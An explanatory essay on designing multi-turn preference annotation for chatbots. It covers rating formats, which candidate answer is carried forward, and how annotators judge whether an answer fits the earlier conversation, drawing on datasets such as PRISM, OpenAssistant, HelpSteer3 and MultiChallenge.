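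Recording a grade at every turn adds little work. But one annotator may choose "slightly better" where another would choose "better", and companies may train their annotators to use the scale differently, as Wang and colleagues suspected in HelpSteer3. Grades are therefore more useful for setting aside doubtful choices than for measuring preferences exactly.

A tie option lets annotators say they have no preference, which they did 20% of the time in Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment. A forced choice makes these cases look like preferences. But if ties are allowed in a live conversation, the software has to choose how to continue. In PRISM, it picks at random when the highest scores are equal.

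### Scores for each answer

PRISM participants rate each candidate by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The system records a number from 1 to 100 but doesn't show it, so that participants don't try to match their earlier scores. Unlike a choice, the scores can show that both answers were poor. If the two candidates in turn 3 get 20 and 25, the conversation has gone wrong, even though the participant chose one of them.

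Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that the slider takes more thought than a simple choice and that scores are harder to compare between people. Using the slider at every turn adds to the effort. A participant may also become stricter or more generous during the conversation, so a drop from 80 to 60 doesn't necessarily mean the answers got worse.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found similar agreement between annotators whether they chose between answers or rated them separately, although people often assume that choices are more reliable. But the preference inferred from a student's separate ratings exactly matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time. Some students may have changed their minds between sessions, but researchers still shouldn't assume that they can switch from one format to the other halfway through a project.

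### Written reasons

A written reason can show why an annotator preferred an answer. HelpSteer3 annotators write 10 to 50 words for each comparison, which is manageable because they judge only one turn. Writing that much five times in a conversation would be tedious, and annotators might start repeating themselves or pasting in text. Community Alignment's reviewers removed annotators who repeatedly did poor work, including some who pasted their reasons or seemed to have had an AI write them.

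In PRISM, participants instead comment once, after the conversation, and write 29 words on average. They also rate possible reasons for their first choice of model, such as how well written its answer was. Asking afterwards interrupts the conversation less, but participants have to remember why they made that choice, and the rest of the conversation may affect their explanation. A compromise would be to ask for a reason at a few randomly selected turns.

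Community Alignment's annotators all had to write their reasons in English so that the company managing them could check the quality. This was probably easier for some annotators than for others.

### Rejecting or editing the answers

HelpSteer3 annotators can reject both candidates. Wang and colleagues removed a comparison if any annotator did so. This keeps invalid answers out of the data, but it also removes examples that might show where models fail. In a live conversation, rejecting both candidates leaves no answer to continue from, so the researchers would have to generate new candidates or end the conversation.

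Another solution is to keep the forced choice and ask separately whether each answer is acceptable. Meta did this when it collected Llama 2's safety data. Both answers were unsafe in 35% of the comparisons, both were safe in 47%, and only the preferred one was safe in 18%. Without the extra label, the preferred answers in the unsafe pairs would have looked like good answers. The researchers excluded cases where the annotator preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, because they believed people would prefer the safer answer. The remaining data can't be used to test that belief.

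Llama 3's annotators could also improve the answer they had chosen, either by editing it themselves or by giving the model feedback and having it try again. Some prompts therefore had three ranked answers, with the edited version first, the original choice second and the rejected answer last. If both candidate answers included runs for the runner, an annotator could replace them with exercises for her to check with her doctor, and the training data would then contain a better answer than either model had produced.

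Editing takes longer than choosing, demands more of the annotator, and may not always improve the answer. When Meta's researchers compared 180 answers written by people with those of an early Llama 2 model, the model's were often just as good. If a long conversation continues from the edited answers and annotators correct every mistake, the data will also contain few examples of an assistant recovering from its own errors.

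## Continuing the conversation: which answer is carried forward

After the annotator has judged the candidates, one answer has to become part of the conversation history. Most projects use the annotator's favourite, which Lambert's *Preference Data* describes as the traditional approach. Researchers can also continue from the worst answer, stay with one model, pick an answer at random, or continue the conversation separately from several answers.

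The rule matters because annotators can judge answers only in the conversations it produces. If the injured runner's conversation continues from a plan with three runs, a good answer in turn 4 has to start by correcting the assistant's mistake. A project that always continues from the better plan will record few such corrections.

### Keeping the better answer or the worse one

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic showed crowdworkers two answers to each message, and the conversation continued from whichever answer the crowdworker picked. In the helpfulness task, crowdworkers asked for help with any text-based task and picked the more helpful and honest answer. In the red-teaming task, they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful answer.

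| Phase | Source of the candidates | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-teaming comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | An early chat model, before training on these choices | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | An early chat model whose answers a reward model had filtered, usually keeping the best of 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Models trained on earlier choices and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | None |

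These rounded figures add up to 118,000 helpfulness and 44,000 red-teaming comparisons. At about four comparisons per conversation, that is roughly 30,000 helpfulness and 11,000 red-teaming conversations.

The helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on, while the red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. Bai and colleagues chose the second rule so that crowdworkers could fully exploit a model's weaknesses. They later advised anyone training harmless chat models to continue mainly from the better answers, because the difference between the two datasets had made it hard to train one model to be both helpful and harmless.

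Their advice concerns the conversation histories more than the choices themselves. With only two candidates, picking the more harmful one also identifies the less harmful one, so researchers could ask which answer is better and still continue from the worse one. Most interfaces instead use a single click both to record the preference and to select the answer carried forward.

The two Anthropic datasets are a poor test of the continuation rule because, if the later turns of the helpfulness conversations look better, the task or improved models could also be the reason. About 95% of the red-teaming comparisons come from the base phase, compared with 37% of the helpfulness comparisons. Comparing only the base phases would rule out improved models as an explanation.

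In the rule-breaking task that Glaese and colleagues set for DeepMind's Sparrow project, participants did not steer the conversation by picking the worse of two answers, so these conversations are probably closer to what a determined attacker would experience with a released chatbot.

### How much the rule changes the histories

A calculation shows how strongly the rule can filter a dataset. Suppose each candidate independently has a 20% chance of containing a flaw, such as a factual error. Suppose also that the annotator sees two candidates per turn and always notices a flaw.

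If the conversation continues from the better answer, a flaw enters the history only when both candidates have one, whereas if it continues from the worse answer, a flaw in either candidate is enough. In ordinary use, the user gets a single answer, so the chance of a flaw stays at 20% per turn. The share of histories with at least one flaw is 1 minus the chance that all three turns are free of flaws.

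| Answer carried forward | Chance of a flaw per turn | Histories with a flaw after three turns |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 1 − 0.96³ = 11.5% |
| One sampled answer, as in ordinary use | 0.2 | 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% |
| The worse of two | 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36 | 1 − 0.64³ = 73.8% |

About half of ordinary conversations would therefore contain a flawed answer before turn 4, compared with about one in nine in a dataset that carries the better answer forward. That dataset would still include many flawed answers, but mostly as rejected candidates that nobody had to respond to.

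Showing more candidates makes the filter stronger. If the annotator keeps the best of four, a flawed answer is carried forward only when all four are flawed, so about 0.5% of histories contain a flaw after three turns. The share is 93% if the annotator keeps the worst of four.

Assuming independence overstates the filter's effect. Two answers from the same model often share a mistake, especially if the model has misunderstood the user. If both candidates were always flawed or sound together, every rule would leave a flaw in 48.8% of histories. With a correlation of 0.5 between their flaws, keeping the better answer would leave a flaw in 32% of histories and keeping the worse one in 63%.

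Mistakes may also lead to further mistakes. An assistant that has scheduled one run despite the ban may be more likely to schedule another. Flawed histories would then contain more flaws each. The table shows the percentage of histories with at least one flaw, so its figures would not change as long as the chance of a first flaw stayed the same.

### When annotators miss the flaw

Real annotators don't always notice mistakes. With two candidates, exactly one is flawed 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8), and both are flawed 4% of the time. If the annotator recognises the flawed answer as the worse one with probability *a*, the chance that a flaw enters the history is:

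- 0.04 + 0.32 × (1 − *a*) when the preferred answer continues
- 0.04 + 0.32 × *a* when the answer judged worse continues

The next table gives the share of histories with a flaw after three turns.

| How often the annotator recognises the flawed answer as worse | Preferred answer continues | Answer judged worse continues |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 11.5% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 20.1% | 69.7% |
| 80% | 28.1% | 65.1% |
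| 63% | 40.4% | 56.4% |
| 50% (guessing) | 48.8% | 48.8% |
| 30% | 60.1% | 35.5% |

The 63% row uses a figure from Bai and colleagues, whose crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons. Agreement is an imperfect measure of how well crowdworkers spot flaws, because many pairs differ only in matters of taste and the researchers may also be wrong. Crowdworkers probably do better when a mistake is obvious. But if their accuracy were that low, keeping the preferred answer would do little to reduce flaws in the conversation histories.

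In the last row, annotators like the flaw, such as telling the runner that she can jog, so continuing from the preferred answer produces more histories with that flaw than ordinary use does. The same rule can remove factual errors from a dataset while adding flattery.

### Comparing two models in one conversation

The continuation rule also affects evaluations. When Smith and colleagues had participants compare two chatbots turn by turn, each conversation continued from the chosen answer, so both chatbots responded to a history that could include answers from either one. Bai and colleagues used a similar method to compare their models.

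Carrying forward the preferred answer can hide a weak chatbot's problems. Suppose one chatbot makes a mistake in 10% of its answers and the other in 30%, and the annotator always picks the better answer. After three turns, only 8.7% of the shared histories contain a mistake, compared with 27% and 66% if each chatbot held its own conversation. The weaker chatbot still loses many individual comparisons, but it rarely has to continue a conversation that contains its own mistakes. The method can show which chatbot writes the better next answer, but separate conversations are a better test of which one can sustain a conversation.

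### Locking in the winning model

In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues carried forward a model as well as an answer. The model that won the first turn generated both candidate answers in every later turn. For each opening message, the software requested answers from four models drawn at random from 21, but it dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds, so participants sometimes saw fewer than four answers.

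Participants had to complete at least two turns, and the researchers asked them to vary the length of their conversations between two and ten. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The most common length was two turns, and the longest was 22.

After turn 1, the average score rose and the gap between scores narrowed. Kirk and colleagues attribute both changes to the switch to each participant's favourite model, so the changes may not mean that people grow more satisfied and less discriminating as a conversation continues.

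The gap is smaller partly because there are two scores instead of four. The highest and lowest of four scores tend to be further apart than two scores, even if the answers vary just as much in quality. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 100, the average gap would be 60 points for four answers and 33 for two.

The average score in turn 1 includes the losing models, which then drop out, so the average would rise after turn 1 even if the winner's answers stayed equally good. Comparing later scores only with the winner's first score can instead suggest a decline that isn't real. A model may win turn 1 partly because it happened to write an unusually good answer, and its next answers will then tend to score lower.

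A fairer test would start at turn 2, because the number of candidates and the model stay the same from then on. It should also follow the same conversations throughout, since participants who stopped after two turns may have differed from those who continued. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (Tannenbaum, 2026) does this with 1,283 PRISM conversations of at least five turns to study how requests build up. But this sample doesn't show whether people who keep talking are typical. Tannenbaum also notes that PRISM can't show how often people would naturally continue, because PRISM required a second turn.

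Comparing the same two sources at every turn also separates the effect of time from the effect of a change in the candidates. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) did this over 23 turns, with one answer from a language model and one from a person. In 20 of the turns, most participants preferred the human answer, and the paper found no significant trend across turns. However, the share preferring the model's answer ranged from 5% in turn 12 to 68% in turn 19, so a modest trend would be hard to detect.

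### Continuing from a random candidate

If both candidate answers come from the same model with its normal settings, continuing from one picked at random gives the same mix of conversation histories as ordinary use, where the user sees only one answer. Annotators could still say which answer they prefer, but their preference would not affect the rest of the conversation, so the mix would not depend on how good their judgement is.

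Anthropic, PRISM and OpenAssistant did not carry forward a random answer as their general rule, although PRISM breaks ties at random. One probable reason is that random selection frustrates participants. A runner who picks the gentle plan and then has to continue from the other one may think the software ignored her choice. Her next message may also be a complaint about the interface instead of something she would normally say to an assistant. Telling participants about the rule in advance should help, but it could make them care less about their choices.

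Carrying forward a randomly chosen answer reproduces ordinary use only if the candidate answers resemble those a chatbot would ordinarily give. Community Alignment's answers are deliberately varied, so a random pick would produce conversations in which the assistant's outlook kept changing.

Annotators' choices have no effect on the histories in HelpSteer3 either, because Wang and colleagues fixed them in advance.

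### Following several branches

Researchers can also continue the conversation from more than one candidate answer. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that more than 13,500 volunteers built this way. Each opening message is the root of a conversation tree. The message can have several answers, each answer can have its own follow-up message, and so on. Any path from the root to a later message is a conversation, which the researchers call a thread.

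Volunteers also wrote most of the assistant's answers. A volunteer usually did one small task at a time, such as writing an opening message, answering as the assistant, replying as the user, or ranking answers to the same message. This way, the researchers didn't lose a whole conversation when someone stopped taking part.

The published settings, which changed during the project, called for two answers to each user message, one follow-up to each answer, and three rankings. They aimed for nine messages per tree, which is exactly enough for two full turns:

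- one opening message
- two answers to it
- one follow-up to each answer, making two
- two answers to each follow-up, making four

Continuing from both answers gives one pair to compare in turn 1 and two pairs in turn 2. Continuing only from the preferred answer would take six messages over the same two turns and give one pair per turn. A third full turn would bring the tree to 21 messages, because the number of branches doubles each turn. The settings also allowed longer trees with less branching.

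The dataset contains 66,497 conversation trees, but 52,159 of them consist only of an opening message that was still waiting to be selected. The researchers count 10,968 trees as complete, and these average 8.4 messages each.

The main benefit is that lower-ranked answers can also receive follow-ups. A tree could show what happens after the assistant gives the runner a running plan and after it gives her gentle exercise. But reviewers and moderators removed spam and unsuitable messages, so some of the worst answers never received a follow-up.

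A difference between two branches may also come from the people who wrote the user's replies. One volunteer may respond to the running plan with a question about shoes, while another responds to the gentle plan by mentioning knee pain. The guidelines encouraged variety, and volunteers could change the subject. Researchers could isolate the effect of the earlier answer by using the same general follow-up, such as "Give me week two", in both branches.

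Different people also play the user in the same conversation, so no one person has a need that lasts throughout it or remembers the original goal. This makes OpenAssistant's threads less suitable for studying how one person's trust or frustration develops. A single annotator could explore both branches, but what they learned in the first would affect how they approached the second.

### Choosing a rule

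Continuing from the preferred answer is a sensible default for training a helpful assistant. It is natural for participants and produces conversations like the ones developers want. Its main weakness is that few of these conversations contain earlier mistakes. Researchers can include more by starting some conversations from a flawed history or by occasionally carrying forward the rejected answer.

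Continuing from the worst answer suits a search for serious failures because it lets an attacker build on every weakness, including some that would rarely appear several times in a row. Because it makes such runs more common, the method is a poor way to estimate how often conversations go wrong in practice.

A study of behaviour over time needs candidate answers that stay comparable from turn to turn. The simplest design uses one model throughout and continues from an answer picked at random. To test whether an early mistake causes later ones, it is better to branch, continuing the conversation separately from each answer, because both versions then share the same beginning. Branching adds more turns to annotate, so it is practical only for short conversations or a small sample of turns.

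PRISM's design is useful for letting participants compare many models once and then talk to one they like. Researchers who mainly want to compare the models over several turns would learn more by randomly choosing which model continues the conversation, because otherwise a model that loses the first turn never writes a second answer in that conversation.

A mixed rule may be the best choice for a large, general-purpose dataset. For example, the software could carry forward the preferred answer 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. Most conversations would feel normal, and the dataset would still include some histories containing answers that annotators rejected.

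### What to log

Other researchers can only correct for the continuation rule if they know which answer continued and why. The choice alone isn't enough. For turn 3 of the runner's conversation under the mixed rule, the record could include these extra entries:

| Extra entry | Example for turn 3 |
|---|---|
| Continuation rule | Preferred answer with probability 0.8, rejected answer with probability 0.2 |
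| Answer carried forward | A, although the annotator preferred B |
| Meaning of the choice | B is the better answer |
| Source of each candidate | Model version, settings and any special instructions |
| Order on the screen | B first, A second |
| Use in training | Included |

With these probabilities, a researcher can estimate what would have happened if the software had picked either answer with equal probability. Each turn that continued from the preferred answer gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and each that continued from the rejected answer gets 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5. A conversation's weight is the product of its turns' weights. After three turns, a history built only from preferred answers has a weight of 0.24, and one built only from rejected answers has a weight of 15.6. A few unusual conversations can therefore dominate the results, so the method works best for short histories or large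 datasets.

If the conversation always continues from the preferred answer, weighting can't make such a correction, because the dataset contains no conversations that follow a rejected answer.

PRISM records the turn, model and score of every answer, and marks which one the participant rated highest. According to its documentation, the software broke ties at random, but the dataset contains 27,437 of these marks for 27,172 turns, so some turns must have more than one marked answer. For those turns, the mark alone doesn't show which answer was carried forward. The answers are also stored in a random order that doesn't match the order on the screen, so their order can't be used to check whether people favoured the first answer they saw.

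Not knowing which answers were carried forward can limit later research. PRISM has several candidate answers for each user message instead of a single transcript, so Tannenbaum used only the users' messages rather than guess which answers formed the history. However, a message such as "not that one" still depends on an answer that the analysis leaves out. Tannenbaum recommends recording the user's latest message, the requests built up so far, and the assistant's earlier answers together with any system instructions. Researchers can then check whether a new answer reflects something the user just said, an earlier request or the assistant's earlier wording.

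It is also safer to keep discarded comparisons in the log and mark them as excluded from training. Bai and colleagues removed the choices with the weakest preferences from their data, but one of the two answers presumably still became part of the conversation. A researcher who sees only the remaining comparisons could assume that the answer carried forward from turn 2 to turn 3 was clearly preferred, when the choice was close to a guess.

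The annotator's code matters here too, because one person's taste can shape many conversation histories. If an annotator always picks the most cheerful answer, all their later turns will follow cheerful answers. At one stage, roughly 20 crowdworkers had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. In Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues report a median of 26 conversations per annotator and a maximum of 249.

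## Judging whether an answer fits the conversation so far

Even with a complete log of the conversation, the annotator has to decide which candidate answer suits it. Contextual appropriateness is how well an answer fits what the user has said, asked for and revealed so far. An accurate, well-written answer can still be wrong for the user at that point in the conversation.

### What the annotator has to check

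"Does it fit?" is too vague to help much as an instruction, so it is better divided into six checks. The table applies them to turn 3 of the runner's conversation.

| Check | Question for the annotator | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | What do the user's words refer to? | "Week two" means the second week of the plan from turn 1 |
| Limits | Has the user stated a limit that still applies? | No running for six weeks |
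| Facts about the user | What has the user revealed that affects the answer? | She has a medical problem, but hasn't said what it is |
| Current goal | What is the user trying to achieve now? | Probably to stay fit until she can run again |
| Tone | Does the manner suit the situation? | Some sympathy, without a lecture |
| Question or answer | Would a question be more useful than an answer? | Perhaps, because only she can find out what her doctor allows |

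Suppose candidate A, the week with three runs, has target speeds and a neat timetable, while candidate B, which reminds the runner of the ban and suggests gentle exercise, is a few plain lines. A fits the literal request better because it follows on from week one. But B is the better answer, because A could injure the runner and good formatting doesn't make up for that. An annotator who only counted the checks each answer passed might wrongly rate them as equal.

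B still involves some guesswork, because exercise that is fine for someone with a sore knee may be bad for someone with a heart problem. Another candidate could ask what her doctor allows. Asking is worthwhile when the missing fact would change the answer and a wrong guess would have serious consequences. However, annotators who compare single answers may mark down a clarifying question because they can't see the better plan it would lead to.

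Annotators can also apply the history too rigidly. If the runner had written in turn 3 that her doctor now allowed her to run, A would be the right choice. If she had asked for a pasta recipe, a reminder of the ban would be out of place. Annotators need to work out which earlier information still holds and whether it matters for the latest message.

### Leaving the standard to intuition

The simplest instruction is to pick the best answer. Raters in one of the two tasks for DeepMind's Sparrow chatbot did this, using their own idea of "best".

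Annotators who rely on intuition can catch faults that nobody anticipated. A reply might respect the doctor's ban but sound like a scolding, and most people would notice that without a rule about scolding. They can also weigh several considerations at once, which is hard to write instructions for.

Nothing prompts annotators to look back at turn 2, so they may choose an answer for its polish even if it breaks the ban set there. Without a written reason, researchers can't tell whether the annotator missed the ban or chose to disregard it.

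### Written rules and separate ratings

In Sparrow's other task, participants judged the chatbot against one of 23 written rules. Glaese and colleagues kept each rule short and understandable on its own because participants considered a different rule in each conversation. Some rules concerned helpfulness, such as staying on topic and not repeating things, and others covered stereotypes, threats, and legal, financial or medical advice. The researchers didn't intend the list to be complete, and they trained Sparrow on general preferences as well as rule judgements.

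A written rule can expose a fault in an attractive answer only if the rule covers that fault. Candidate A would pass rules about staying on topic and avoiding threats. A rule against medical advice might even count against B, since B suggests exercise for someone with a medical problem. To catch A's fault, researchers would need a rule that refers to the conversation, such as "Do not recommend anything the user has said they must avoid."

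Such a rule must also specify how far back the annotator should look. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), researchers labelled replies from the companion chatbot Replika as harmful or non-harmful relative to the user's preceding message. They did so because the same supportive wording can help someone with a minor worry and harm someone in acute danger. In the runner's case, looking at only the preceding message isn't enough, because the ban came a turn earlier.

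Another approach is to have annotators rate single turns and whole conversations separately. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *INTERMT*, describe a dataset of conversations that mix text and images. AI models wrote both the questions and the answers, starting from 15,604 opening questions, so the annotators were outside readers. They first rated individual turns on four qualities, including text quality and coherence with the context. They then rated the whole conversation on five more:

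- awareness of context
- helpfulness and completeness
- recognition of crucial steps
- consistency between text and images
- consistency of style

The dataset contains 32,459 sets of these judgements, with written explanations and suggestions for improvement.

Turn-level and conversation-level ratings can differ. Chen and colleagues found that answers could score well individually while the conversation drifted away from what the user wanted and left out important steps. The runner's assistant might give sensible answers about stretching, then diet, then shoes, without ever returning to her training. Each answer would deserve a good turn-level rating. The conversation-level rating would show that something went wrong, but not where, so researchers need both.

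Nine ratings are a lot of work, and they may not measure nine different things. In InterMT, ratings of how well the pictures matched the text correlated at up to 0.81 with ratings of picture quality. Chen and colleagues suggest that people need to see a picture clearly before they can judge whether it matches. Alternatively, an attractive picture may raise all the ratings. The same could happen with a well-written running plan if annotators rate its text quality just before its fit with the conversation.

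### A question written for one conversation

Researchers can also turn the relevant part of the history into a question about the answer, as Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025) did in *MultiChallenge*, a test of chat models. In one conversation, a user asks for a restaurant, mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A human annotator wrote a question for the judge about whether any of the recipes contained nuts, which anyone can answer without reading the conversation.

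The researchers had a language model judge answers using these questions, and its verdicts matched those of human raters about 94% of the time. When the model received the full conversation and general criteria, the match was only about 37%. The human raters had failed roughly three quarters of the answers, so with general criteria the model must have passed many answers that people rejected, presumably because it missed the important detail.

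Human annotators may not improve as much as in this experiment, because they may be better at finding the detail themselves. The method is also slow. Trained annotators needed an average of 74 minutes to finish one test conversation with its question, even when they started from an AI-written draft. In live annotation, nobody can write the question in advance, because nobody knows what the user will reveal.

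The questions can be wrong too. *MultiChallenge Update* (Gupta and Siegel, 2026) reports that Scale AI, the company behind the test, revised 54 of the tasks. Some questions were too loose, and in some conversations the test accepted only one of several reasonable answers.

For most projects, it is probably best to let annotators choose freely and then answer one fixed question, such as "Does either answer ignore something the user said earlier?" Asking the question first would make annotators more careful but would also influence their choice. That influence is fine if the aim is to train a model to respect the history, but it is a problem if the aim is to find out what people prefer without prompting.

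### The same words judged with and without history

Much of the early evidence on how conversation history affects judgements comes from research on toxic comments. A reply such as "Great argument!" sounds friendly until the reader sees that it answers an insult.

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, had two separate groups of crowdworkers judge whether 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages were toxic. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. Each comment received three judgements per group. The majority label differed between the groups for 13 comments (5.2%). Nine of these were labelled toxic only with context, and four only without it.

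Since the groups contained different people, some of these labels might have changed even without the extra context. Having a second group label the answers without context would have shown how many.

Later experiments found changes in the opposite direction. *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context* (2021) compared toxicity scores for online comments with and without the previous comment. Most scores stayed the same, but when they changed, the comment was usually rated less toxic in context. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) summarises another experiment, in which annotators relabelled 8,000 tweets. They judged 18% abusive without the earlier messages in the thread and 10% with them. At least 8% of the labels therefore changed, and more if some tweets were judged abusive only in context.

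Whether context makes a post look more or less toxic can also depend on whom the post is about. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), added context made some apparently harmless posts about Muslims, women and Black people look toxic. For the other groups in the study, it tended to make posts look less toxic. Researchers therefore can't correct labels collected without history by making them all stricter or all more lenient.

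Context has a clearer effect when researchers choose it to make a difference. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) draws on CASE-Bench, a dataset of 450 requests on sensitive subjects. Each request comes with one context meant to make it safe and another meant to make it unsafe, and 21 people judged each request in each context. The researchers excluded four of the 45 categories because context made no significant difference to the judgments. In one of those, crimes involving children, people judged every request unsafe in both contexts. The results show that people can respond to context, but they don't measure how often it matters in ordinary conversations.

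### Evidence from conversations with assistants

Studies of toxicity probably understate how much annotators need the earlier conversation to judge chatbot answers. Annotators can often recognise an insult by itself, but they can't tell from a running plan alone that the user isn't allowed to run.

*Context Does Matter* (Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke, 2024) used material closer to a chat with an assistant. The researchers took recommendations from 40 conversations about films and had three crowdworkers judge each one after seeing none, part or all of the earlier conversation. Crowdworkers who saw none of it judged more recommendations relevant and more of them useful. The researchers think that crowdworkers gave a favourable rating when they had no evidence against the answer.

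*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) contains more serious cases. Researchers scored the safety of real health conversations twice, with and without a profile of what was known about the user. Some conversations fell from the highest safety score to the lowest when the profile was included. In some of these, ChatGPT had given standard advice that was dangerous for that person. In others, it had replied supportively, which was inappropriate because the person's profile showed an acute mental health problem. The paper presents four such conversations as illustrations, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

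*Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026), which drew partly on conversations from PRISM, gives a rough idea of how often earlier messages matter. Researchers had a model answer the last message of each conversation twice, once with the full conversation and once with that message alone. A judge model rated the two answers as materially different in 44.7% of cases (95% confidence interval 34% to 56%). In 26.7% of cases, the recommendation or conclusion changed.

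The judge scored the answer written with the history higher in 36% of cases and lower in 6%. These figures measure a model's answers rather than people's labels, but if the history changes what a good answer looks like in close to 45% of conversations, an annotator who skips it will often judge by the wrong standard.

### How much history to show

Annotators don't always read the context they are shown. When Pavlopoulos and colleagues showed all the earlier comments in preliminary tests, crowdworkers tended to ignore them completely. The researchers then showed only the previous comment and the title, and added a question that required reading the previous comment: was it more, less or equally toxic compared with the comment being rated? A similar question for the runner's conversation might be "What has the user said she can't do?"

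More history can also make a judgement harder. In Siro and colleagues' experiment, annotators' agreement about relevance rose steadily with the amount of history, from a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.70. Their agreement about usefulness rose from 0.64 to 0.68 with part of the history, then fell to 0.56 with all of it. When judging usefulness, annotators also saw the user's next message, where the user sometimes mentioned a new film, leaving it unclear whether the recommendation had helped. The experiment used only 40 conversations, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

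Siro and colleagues also tried replacing the conversation history with only the user's first request for a film. The ratings took much less effort and were about as consistent as those made with the whole conversation, because users in these conversations rarely changed what they wanted. The runner's first request is for a 10 km plan, so an annotator who saw only that and the latest message would choose candidate A. A summary written by a language model would be safer if it included the ban.

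There is probably a point at which extra history adds little. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, used a language model to label what users and chatbots were doing in each exchange. Replacing the labelling model changed three to five times as many labels as quadrupling the history it saw. But even the shortest history included several earlier messages, so the study didn't test labelling with no history. People may also use history differently from models.

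Annotators who took part in the conversation have less to read because they wrote half of it. They can still forget a detail, especially one they invented for the task.

### What models tend to lose over several turns

Annotators are more likely to notice a fault if they know to expect it. The most detailed evidence on typical faults comes from Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They split each of 600 tasks with checkable answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, into pieces. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one example, the first message asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he needs 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes.

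The researchers ran each task ten times with each of 15 models, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when they received a task in pieces over several messages than when they received the original task in one message. When they received all the reworded pieces in one message, they scored about 95% as high as on the original, so the rewording was not the main cause of the drop.

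The models could often still do the tasks, but not reliably. Laban and colleagues compared each model's good runs (the 90th percentile of its scores on a task) with its bad runs (the 10th percentile). Good runs were only 16% worse in the split version, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled, to about 50 points. This partly helps preference annotation, because two candidates from one model may differ a lot in a late turn. But both candidates share a history, so if the conversation has already gone wrong, both may be poor.

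Laban and colleagues identified four habits behind the failures. The examples in the table are invented.

| Habit | What it might look like in the runner's conversation |
|---|---|
| Answering before the user has given enough information | A full exercise programme, with no question about what the doctor allows |
| Relying too much on an earlier wrong answer | The original running plan with shorter runs |
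| Giving too much weight to the first and last turns | An ordinary week two, because the ban came in the middle |
| Writing too much | A reminder of the ban at the top, and a "light jog" on Friday |

The last example is the easiest to miss, because an annotator who reads only the opening will think that the answer respects the ban.

Repeating all the pieces in a final message helped, but only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when it received the pieces over several messages, 77% when a final message repeated them all, and 91% when it received them in a single message with no conversation before it. The earlier exchange, including the model's own wrong attempts, apparently still lowered its score after the reminder.

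These scores also favor the models. According to the 2026 conference version of *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, each conversation received the score of its best answer, even if that wasn't the last. But the simulated users withheld information more systematically than most people would.

MultiChallenge covers more everyday requests, with 273 test conversations of four kinds. The table gives the best human-judged score among six leading models for each kind.

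| What the model has to do | Example | Conversations | Best score in the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep following an instruction | Suggest only films suitable for children | 69 | 59% |
| Use a fact from an earlier turn | Avoid nuts in a dessert recipe | 113 | 42% |
| Edit the right version of a text | Return to the schedule from before a change | 41 | 39% |
| Stay coherent with its earlier answers | Point out a setup step that the user has skipped | 50 | 45% |

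The best model overall, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 41.4%. Scores were low partly because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept only conversations in which at least three of the six models failed. Longer conversations weren't noticeably harder than shorter ones. The difficulty seems to have come from connecting the right earlier detail to the final request, so annotators need to read short conversations carefully too.

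In the test's conversations about following instructions, users never contradict their original instruction, so a model could do well by sticking to old instructions even when a real user would no longer want them followed. Annotators also have to watch for that fault.

### Whether newer models have overtaken these scores

In October 2026, the MultiChallenge ranking on Scale Labs, Scale AI's research site, had GPT-6.1 Sol first with 82.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 78.7% and Muse Spark with 75.5%. The margins of error are four to five points, so the order of these three is uncertain.

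The rise from 41.4% somewhat overstates the progress. Scale AI changed the judge model as well as revising the 54 tasks, and it had originally chosen conversations that were hard for the older models. The test is also public, so newer models may have been trained on it. A fairer starting point is the 65.7% that Gemini 3 Pro scored after the revision, which was still the top result when Gupta and Siegel wrote in March 2026.

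Progress on split tasks looks slower. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment with models from GPT-5 onwards, and the average loss in accuracy fell from 39% to 33%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python programming. Laban suspects losses could be larger in real use, because the simulated users didn't change their minds as real users do.

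Current models differ a good deal in how well they ask instead of guessing. Another Scale Labs test, HiL-Bench, measures whether AI agents notice that information is missing and ask for it. Muse Wonder 1.0 led the October ranking with 79.7%, while GPT-6 Astra scored 65.3%. An agent working on a task isn't quite the same as an assistant in a chat, but the difference in scores is a reason to keep the check on whether the assistant should have asked a question instead.

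As models improve, annotators will see fewer obvious cases of forgetting, such as a chatbot giving an ordinary running plan to a user who said earlier that a doctor had forbidden running. Annotators will more easily miss the cases that remain, because people who rarely find a fault tend to stop looking for it. Attention tests that annotators can pass only by reading the earlier turns therefore become more useful.

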